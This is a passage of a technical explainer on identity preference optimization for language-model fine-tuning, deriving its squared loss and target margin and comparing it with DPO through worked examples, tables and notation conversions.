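# Identity preference optimization: training a language model towards a fixed preference margin

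## Learning from pairs of responses, and why DPO's loss has no stopping point

Identity preference optimization (IPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. IPO is a variant of the slightly older direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same data. The two methods differ in their loss, the number that training reduces. DPO's loss keeps shrinking for as long as the model moves the two answers further apart in probability, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a separation that the developer fixes in advance.

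*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the method as Identity-PO. The paper describes a family of training objectives that each apply some function to the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves this probability unchanged. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the method both "identity preference optimisation" and "identity policy optimisation". Unrelated methods share the initials. *IPO* (2025), subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier", obtains preference labels from a model's own likelihoods, and *A-IPO* (2025), short for adaptive intent-driven preference optimization, models the intention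 behind a user's prompt.

### Pairs, the policy and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the rater preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The rater can be a person or an AI system; Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that most modern DPO training uses labels from a strong model. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, as Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but can often say with confidence which of two answers is better. But a single label shows only which response was preferred, not how much better it was or how many other raters would have agreed.

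A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Responses run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, and in practice everyone works with logarithms (natural logarithms here).

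The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training. Usually this model has already been fine-tuned on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It writes fluently and mostly follows instructions, so developers want the policy to improve on it while staying close to it.

### The objective of RLHF

DPO and IPO both descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score, $r(x,y)$. Finally, they train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses,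 the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

That last phase needs a restraint, and the usual one is a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

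The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from the policy. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses exist and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.37. A policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, so the divergence stays finite even when the other response's probability falls to zero.

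The RLHF objective is then to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that drifts too far ends up chasing scores that mean nothing. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

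### From a difference in reward to a probability

Raters supply comparisons and the objective needs rewards, so something has to connect the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

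The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99, but no finite gap gives exactly 1.

Developers train a reward model on this basis by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over the dataset. The preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. DPO relies on this property.

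### How DPO does without a reward model

RLHF works, but it is cumbersome because it requires an additional network, fresh samples throughout training and a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes some care to keep stable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy directly on the pairs in one stage.

Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any given reward, the best policy is

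$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the reward and the penalty combine into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

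Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big[\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Now subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times a quantity that anyone can compute from the two models:

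$$h = \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{rejected})} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}.$$

This $h$ is the log-ratio margin. It measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the chosen over the rejected response above the reference model's log-odds. Because $\beta h$ equals the difference in reward, it can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy takes over the reward model's job. DPO's loss on a pair is the result:

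$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h).$$

Evaluating DPO's loss takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Training is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of responses and doesn't sample new ones as it runs. This simplicity made DPO popular. Lambert lists several open models from late 2025, including Olmo 3, whose developers still used DPO, though he considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

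### A margin from four probabilities

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected response 0.04. (Real values would be far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) After some training the policy gives them 0.03 and 0.01. Then

$$h = \log\frac{0.03}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.02}{0.04} = 1.10 - (-0.69) = 1.79.$$

The reference model gave the rejected response twice the probability of the chosen one, and the policy gives the chosen response three times the probability of the rejected one. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have therefore risen sixfold, and $h$ is the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is zero for every pair, whichever response the reference model makes more likely.

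The margin does not measure how likely either response is on its own. If the policy had instead given the two responses probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, $h$ would still be 1.79, even though the chosen response would have become much less likely than it was at the start. Researchers call such a fall likelihood displacement. It does not by itself change DPO's loss or any other loss that depends only on $h$.

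### Why the loss never reaches its minimum

The next table shows DPO's loss on one pair as the margin grows, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The third column is $\sigma(\beta h)$, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the recorded preference.

| Margin $h$ | Rise in the odds | Implied probability | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1.79 | 6-fold | 0.545 | 0.608 |
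| 10 | 22,000-fold | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹-fold | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³-fold | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The last column would keep falling if the table went on. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. A sigmoid is always positive, so the slope is negative at every finite margin, and any increase in $h$ lowers the loss, although by less and less as $h$ grows. A loss of this shape, called a logistic loss, approaches zero but never reaches it.

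One rater compared the pair once, so in the data the chosen response won 100 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce 100 per cent only with an infinite difference in reward, which means an infinite margin, so DPO's loss has no stopping point. Since no probability exceeds 1, the margin can grow without limit only if the policy's probability for the rejected response goes to zero.

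Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response independently. Then minimizing DPO's loss sends the margin of every pair to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. But $\beta$ is meant to set the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the difference in reward is finite, the best margin is that difference divided by $\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves the margin. When the difference is infinite, dividing it by $\beta$ still gives an infinite margin. As Fisch and colleagues observe, $\beta$ can then limit how fast the optimizer approaches the extreme solution, but it cannot change that solution.

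A real language model doesn't satisfy the assumptions exactly, since changing the probability of one response shifts many others. Training runs are also finite. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) find that, for an idealized single pair, the margin eventually grows like the logarithm of training time. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, each doubling of the training time would add about 7 to the margin. So a DPO run stops at a finite margin that depends on the learning rate and on how many steps the developer runs.

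All of this holds for pairs whose recorded labels agree. If ten raters judge the same pair and split eight to two, the eight votes pull the margin up and the two pull it down. DPO's average loss then has a finite minimum at $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, which is a margin of about 14 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Xu and colleagues obtain the same formula for labels flipped at random, treating each pair as if it carried the average label. They also flipped labels deliberately in training runs. The final margin was 1,041 with clean labels, 114 with 5 per cent of labels flipped, 97 with 10 per cent and 64 with 20 per cent. The margin falls as more labels are flipped, as the formula predicts, and most of the drop comes with the first 5 per cent. But the noisy values are about four times what the formula gives for an isolated pair. The paper accounts for this gap with one fitted constant for the way pairs interact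 in a shared network.

Disagreement among raters can therefore provide a stopping point, but developers can seldom rely on it. Fisch and colleagues point out that preference datasets typically have one label per pair, or at most a few. A pair on which 80 per cent of people would agree then looks the same in the data as one on which everyone would.

To address this gap, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to aim for a finite margin, even when a pair's only label favors one response. Its squared loss is zero when $h$ equals a target margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises on either side of it. The regularization strength $\tau$, IPO's counterpart to $\beta$, sets the target.

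## How the squared loss and its target are derived

The target margin of $1/(2\tau)$ follows from an objective, much as DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed what that objective rewards, then looked for a loss that has the same best policy and can be computed from recorded pairs. Their derivation treats each prompt separately, so the formulas below leave out $x$.

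### A general objective

Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, which might be the reference model, an older model or a mixture of several. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

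The policy produces $y$, which is compared with a response $y'$ drawn from $\mu$. The regularization strength $\tau$ takes the place of $\beta$ in the RLHF objective. $\Psi$ (psi) can be any function that never falls as the preference probability rises.

One choice for $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over opponents gives $r(y)$ minus a term that is the same for every $y$ and so doesn't affect which policy is best. This version of the objective therefore has the same optimum as RLHF, and hence as DPO.

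Log-odds exaggerate small differences between preference probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, even though the response wins less than one extra comparison in a hundred. When a pair has only one label, the chosen response has a recorded win rate of 1 and its log-odds are infinite, which is why DPO's margin on such pairs has no limit.

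Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore wanted a bounded $\Psi$ and chose the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$. This gives the IPO objective, whose first term is the probability that a response from the policy beats a response from $\mu$.

### The best policy for that objective

The identity version has the form of the RLHF objective with one particular reward, the average probability that $y$ beats an opponent from $\mu$:

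$$p(y \succ \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big].$$

The exact solution of the RLHF objective therefore carries over:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \mu)/\tau}.$$

The reward now lies between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, however one-sided the preferences are. This limit is about 22,000 when $\tau$ is 0.1.

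This reward is the same average that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines as a normalized Borda score, named after the voting rule that credits a candidate for every rival a voter ranks below it. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) derive IPO's optimum for the case where each rater ranks all the responses and pairs are sampled uniformly. The optimum is the reference model's probability times an exponential, whose exponent is the Borda score divided by the product of $\tau$, the number of responses and the number of raters. They checked their proofs in the Lean proof assistant.

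This derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry model. The average $p(y \succ \mu)$ exists even if raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that such cycles can arise in a population even when each individual is consistent.

But IPO still reduces each response to one number, which depends on the responses it is compared with. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.95. If $\mu$ is uniform over the three, A's average probability of winning is 0.53 and B's is 0.63 (a response against itself counts as 0.5). Starting from a uniform reference model, IPO then makes B the most likely response, although most raters prefer A to B. If $\mu$ instead produces A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, A's average is about 0.51 and B's about 0.48,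 so IPO makes A the most likely response.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this holds in general. For every fixed $\mu$, IPO fails to rank a head-to-head winner first under some preferences, but for any given preferences with such a winner, some $\mu$ puts it first. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO's ranking relative to the reference model is the same under every $\mu$, though the sizes of the margins vary. The choice of $\mu$ is therefore part of IPO's objective, and a developer who reuses someone else's dataset inherits its $\mu$.

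### From the best policy to a squared loss

As in DPO, comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant from the formula for $\pi^*$. Write $h(y,y')$ for the log-ratio margin with $y$ in the place of the chosen response and $y'$ in the place of the rejected one. Dividing $\pi^*(y)$ by $\pi^*(y')$ and taking logarithms gives

$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}.$$

There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and the best policy satisfies them all. DPO's derivation would now put $h$ into the Bradley-Terry formula. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead measure how far a policy is from satisfying the equations, by squaring the error in each and averaging:

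$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h(y,y') - \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

An average of squares is never negative, and this one is zero at $\pi^*$.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, also derive the IPO loss, in fewer steps. They treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the difference between two rewards predicts which response wins. Fitting that difference with a squared loss instead of the usual logistic loss gives a reward equal to $p(y \succ \mu)$, up to scale and an added constant. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratios, as DPO does, then gives the IPO loss.

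### Recorded labels in place of preference probabilities

The squared loss is not yet usable. Its target contains $p(y \succ \mu)$, a response's average result against many opponents, while a dataset usually records one comparison per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put the recorded label in its place. Let $I(y,y')$ be 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 if the rater preferred $y'$. The new loss is

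$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h(y,y') - \frac{I(y,y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The new target seems at first to conflict with the original one when raters split evenly on every pair. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, so the original target is 0 and the policy should stay at the reference model. But the label is 1 half of the time, so the new target averages $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau$ is 0.1.

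The error disappears because each pair can appear in either order. In one order, the loss pulls $h(y,y')$ towards 5 on average. In the other, it pulls $h(y',y)$ towards 5, which is the same as pulling $h(y,y')$ towards −5 because $h(y',y) = -h(y,y')$. The two pulls cancel, so the best margin is 0.

The general proof takes a few lines. Write $s(y) = \log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, so that $h(y,y') = s(y) - s(y')$, and multiply out the squares in both losses. The $h^2$ terms are identical, and the squared targets do not depend on the policy. That leaves the cross-terms, in which $h$ multiplies the target. With recorded labels, the cross-term (leaving out the common factor $-2/\tau$) is

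$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I] = \mathbb{E}[s(y)\,I(y,y')] - \mathbb{E}[s(y')\,I(y,y')].$$

In the first part, averaging over the opponent $y'$ turns the label into $p(y \succ \mu)$. In the second, averaging over $y$ turns the label into $1 - p(y' \succ \mu)$, the probability that $y'$ loses. Since $y$ and $y'$ have the same distribution, we can rename $y'$ as $y$ in the second part, and the total is $\mathbb{E}[s(y)(2p(y \succ \mu) - 1)]$.

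With the original target, the cross-term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y) - s(y'))(p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)\,p(y \succ \mu)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]\;\mathbb{E}[p(y \succ \mu)].$$

One response from $\mu$ beats another response from $\mu$ half of the time, so the last average is 1/2, and the two cross-terms are equal. The losses therefore differ only by a constant. Chen and colleagues confirm the result by setting the derivative of the label-based loss to zero and solving the resulting linear equations, which gives the closed form for $\pi^*$.

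The proof uses the fact that $h$ is a difference between a term for $y$ and a term for $y'$, which is true by definition. It also requires data in which both responses are drawn independently from the same $\mu$. Calandriello and colleagues describe collecting such data by sampling two responses from $\mu$ and having a rater or a preference model label them.

A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's does not meet the condition. IPO's loss still has a minimum on such data, but it is generally not at the $\pi^*$ of the original objective. An exact target would need a third response, $y''$, drawn from $\mu$. Comparing both members of the pair with $y''$ takes two labels instead of one and gives the target $[I(y,y'') - I(y',y'')]/\tau$, which has the right average for any $y$ and $y'$.

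### Why each comparison enters twice

A rater who prefers $y$ to $y'$ has also settled the comparison in the reverse order, so every recorded pair supplies two terms of the loss. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the term is $(h - 1/\tau)^2$, where $h$ is the usual margin of chosen over rejected. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the margin is $-h$, so the term is $(-h - 0)^2 = h^2$. Their average is

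$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. This leaves IPO's loss on a pair:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

When $\tau$ is 0.1, the loss for one copy of the comparison is smallest when $h$ is 10, and the loss for the other is smallest when $h$ is 0. The combined loss is smallest halfway between them, when $h$ is 5.

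Nguyen (2025), in *LLM Alignment*, recalls that the derivation seemed "ad-hoc" and the loss counter-intuitive on first reading, though he came to think the idea clever. This step is puzzling partly because one copy of each pair has a target of zero, which pulls the margin back to where it started even though the chosen response wins in both orders.

The best margin depends on how the labels are coded. Coding them as 1 and 0 keeps the $\tau$ in the loss equal to the $\tau$ in the objective. With labels of +1 and −1, both copies would pull $h$ towards $1/\tau$, and the best margin would be twice as large, which is the solution to the objective with half the regularization strength.

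A developer could also use each pair in only one order, picked at random. The average loss would be the same, but any given pair would push the margin towards either 10 or 0 by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include both orders to reduce this variance.

### Two responses and a split vote

Suppose that only two responses exist and that both $\mu$ and the reference model give each a probability of 0.5. If raters always prefer the first response, its preference probability is 1 against the second response and 1/2 against itself, so its average is 3/4. The second response's average is 1/4. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by $\tau$ gives a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, the same as the target in the loss. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the margin is 5 and the policy gives the first response a probability of $\sigma(5)$, or about 0.993.

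If raters prefer the first response with probability $p$, the difference between the averages is $(2p-1)/2$, and the best margin is

$$h^* = \frac{2p - 1}{2\tau}.$$

The label-based loss gives the same answer. A share $p$ of the labels set the margin's target at 5, and the rest set it at −5. The squared loss is smallest at the weighted average of the targets, so $p = 0.8$ gives $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$. The next table compares these margins with DPO's, with $\tau$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1.

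| Share of raters preferring the first response | IPO's best margin | Policy's probability for it under IPO | DPO's best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.731 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.953 | 13.9 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 29.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 0.993 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | infinite |

IPO's margin rises linearly with the share of raters who prefer the first response, while DPO's curves upwards without limit. A single label can still give IPO the wrong target. If 80 per cent of raters would prefer the first response but the dataset contains only one vote, in favour of that response, IPO's target is 5 when the right margin is 3. This error is at most a few units, whereas DPO's is unbounded.

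The optimum matches the target only for isolated pairs. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely, and raters always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. All three pairs have a target of 5, but the policy can't meet them all, because the margin of A over C is the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. The closed form gives averages of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the margins are 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7. These margins are also the least-squares compromise between the three targets.

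In the earlier example, the reference model gave the chosen response half the probability of the rejected one. A margin of 5 multiplies those odds by about 148, so a policy that meets the target gives the chosen response about 74 times the probability of the rejected one. But meeting the target does not always make the chosen response more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response are below $-1/(2\tau)$, a policy with an IPO loss of zero still gives the rejected response a higher probability. When $\tau$ is 0.1, this happens if the reference model gives the rejected response more than about 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

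### What became of the KL penalty

The objective contained a KL divergence, and the final loss does not. Multiplying out the square and scaling by $\tau$ shows what has replaced it:

$$\tau\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = -h + \tau h^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term rewards a larger margin at a constant rate, and the second penalizes large margins in either direction, with weight $\tau$. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) shows that the average of $h^2$ is twice the variance of $\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ if the responses come from the reference model. KL divergence is the mean of the same log-ratio over the policy's own responses.

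The derivation guarantees that the two penalties lead to the same best policy, but not that they behave the same way during training. Tang and colleagues built a small example in which lowering the squared penalty step by step can leave the KL divergence high. When they trained language models on a summarization task, the squared penalty and the KL divergence moved together near the reference model, but less closely as the policy moved away from it.

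### When the best policy is unique

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if $\mu$ and the reference model give positive probability to exactly the same responses, then $\pi^*$ is the loss's only minimum, local or global, among policies that also give those responses positive probability.

The proof describes a policy by its logits, one freely adjustable number per response. Exponentiating and normalizing the logits gives the response probabilities. The loss is quadratic in the logits and curves upward in every direction except one. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the loss nor the probabilities.

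Chen and colleagues add that the comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through a chain of other pairs. If no response in one group is compared with a response in another, the loss does not determine the odds between the two groups. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when $\mu$ leaves out some responses, policies with a minimal IPO loss can even have an unbounded KL divergence. Real preference data always leave out most responses.

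The theorem also assumes that each logit can vary independently. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so the loss need not be convex in those parameters. If the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, though, IPO becomes ordinary linear regression, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the closed-form solution. The fitted parameters are proportional to $1/(2\tau)$, so halving $\tau$ doubles them.

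### Comparing β and τ across papers

Papers write the same loss in several ways, and the number they report as the regularization strength can differ by large factors. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) only renames $\tau$ as $\lambda$. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) write $(\beta h - 1/2)^2$, where $\beta$ is also $\tau$. Tang and colleagues use $(\beta h - 1)^2$, where $\beta$ is $2\tau$. Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ for the reciprocal of $\tau$, so a larger value means weaker regularization.

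| Source | Loss on a pair | Target margin | In terms of $\tau$ | Target if the reported value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | $(h - 1/(2\tau))^2$ | $1/(2\tau)$ | $\tau$ | 5 |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization* | $(h - 1/(2\lambda))^2$ | $1/(2\lambda)$ | $\lambda = \tau$ | 5 |
| *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* | $(\beta h - 1/2)^2$ | $1/(2\beta)$ | $\beta = \tau$ | 5 |
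| Tang and colleagues | $(\beta h - 1)^2$ | $1/\beta$ | $\beta = 2\tau$ | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | $(h - \beta/2)^2$ | $\beta/2$ | $\beta = 1/\tau$ | 0.05 |

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that many developers use for preference training, describes IPO's beta as the reciprocal of the gap between the log-likelihood ratios. Read literally, that gives a target of $1/\beta$, twice the original formula's $1/(2\beta)$, so it's best to check the formula in the code. It also matters whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens.

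The forms also differ in overall scale. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) write the loss as above in their preprint, but the conference version multiplies the square by $\tau$. This leaves the minimum in the same place but changes the slope at the start of training. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the initial slope with respect to $h$ is −10 in the preprint's form, −1 in the conference version's and −0.1 in the form $(\tau h - 1/2)^2$. A learning rate that suits one form may not suit another, although optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove most of the difference.

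DPO's $\beta$ has no exact equivalent in IPO. Tang and colleagues offer an approximate conversion for small margins, where any smooth loss is roughly quadratic. By their rule, DPO with a given $\beta$ initially behaves like IPO with $\tau = \beta/4$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.025 and a target of 20, rather than the target of 5 that setting $\tau = \beta$ would give.

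The rule implies that, in Tang and colleagues' notation, DPO needs twice the $\beta$ of IPO for the same restraint. In their summarization experiments, the squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the other losses at about 10, a difference in the expected direction but larger than the rule implies. Comparing the two methods at the same $\beta$ therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of a stronger or weaker restraint.

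## How the loss pulls, and what happens past the target

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $h$ determines how a pair's margin reaches the target and what happens if it goes past it. Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. The slope is $2(h - 1/(2\tau))$ for IPO and $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ for DPO.

| Margin $h$ | IPO slope ($\tau = 0.1$) | DPO slope ($\beta = 0.1$) |
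|---|---|---|
| −50 | −110 | −0.099 |
| −10 | −30 | −0.073 |
| 0 | −10 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.038 |
| 10 | +10 | −0.027 |
| 50 | +90 | −0.0007 |

IPO's slopes are hundreds of times larger than DPO's, but the scale depends on how one writes the loss, so it matters more how each slope changes as the margin grows. DPO's slope is still 54 per cent of its starting value at a margin of 10 and about 1 per cent at 50, and it never changes sign. IPO's slope reaches zero at a margin of 5, and at 10 it is as steep as at the start, with the opposite sign.

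The slope is only one factor in the gradient that updates the model's parameters $\theta$. For any loss $L$ that depends on $h$ alone,

$$\nabla_\theta L = L'(h)\,\nabla_\theta h, \qquad \nabla_\theta h = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{rejected}).$$

The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of the second expression. For a given pair and policy, IPO and DPO therefore move the parameters along the same line. Their steps differ in size and, past IPO's target, in direction. An IPO step there lowers the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, even when the label is correct.

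### Fading, stopping and reversing

Tang and colleagues place both methods in a family they call generalized preference optimization (GPO). Every loss in this family has the form $f(\beta h)$, where $f$ slopes downwards at zero so that training starts by raising the margin. They take their examples of $f$ from older work on classification. In the next table, $z = \beta h$ and the slopes are with respect to $z$.

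| Loss | $f(z)$ | Slope well past $z = 1$ | Slope when $z$ is very negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | negative, fading | levels off at −1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | negative, fading | steepens exponentially |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | negative, fading | fades to zero |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | zero | −1 |
| Truncated squared | $(\max(0, 1-z))^2$ | zero | steepens linearly |
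| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | positive, steepening | steepens linearly |

The slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With the hinge loss, which the earlier method SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses, a pair stops contributing to the gradient once $h$ reaches $1/\beta$. The slope of the squared loss changes sign past the target, so the loss pushes the margin back down if a pair overshoots.

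The hinge loss stops pulling once a pair reaches its target, which keeps that pair's margin finite. But margins add up across pairs, so the top and bottom of a ranking can still end up far apart. Suppose that raters agree on one ranking of eleven responses, that the dataset compares every pair once, and that the target is 5. The hinge loss reaches zero only when each response is at least 5 above the next, which puts the top response at least 50 above the bottom one. IPO's best policy puts it only 9.1 above. Pairs far apart in the ranking overshoot their target and pull back, while neighbouring pairs fall short and push outwards, and the policy settles where these pulls balance. As the ranking gets longer, the spread under the hinge loss grows without limit, but under IPO it never exceeds $1/\tau$, which is 10 here.

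Reversal has a cost too. The squared loss penalizes a policy for favouring the better response by more than the target, which can hardly count as a mistake if the better response really is much better. The truncated squared loss removes this penalty by flattening the right-hand side of the curve, but it also gives up the limit on the total spread. (In the summarization runs of Tang and colleagues, the truncated and ordinary versions did best at about the same $\beta$.)

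### Why the losses look alike at first

None of these differences shows much at the beginning of training. When $h$ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates any smooth loss in the family:

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2.$$

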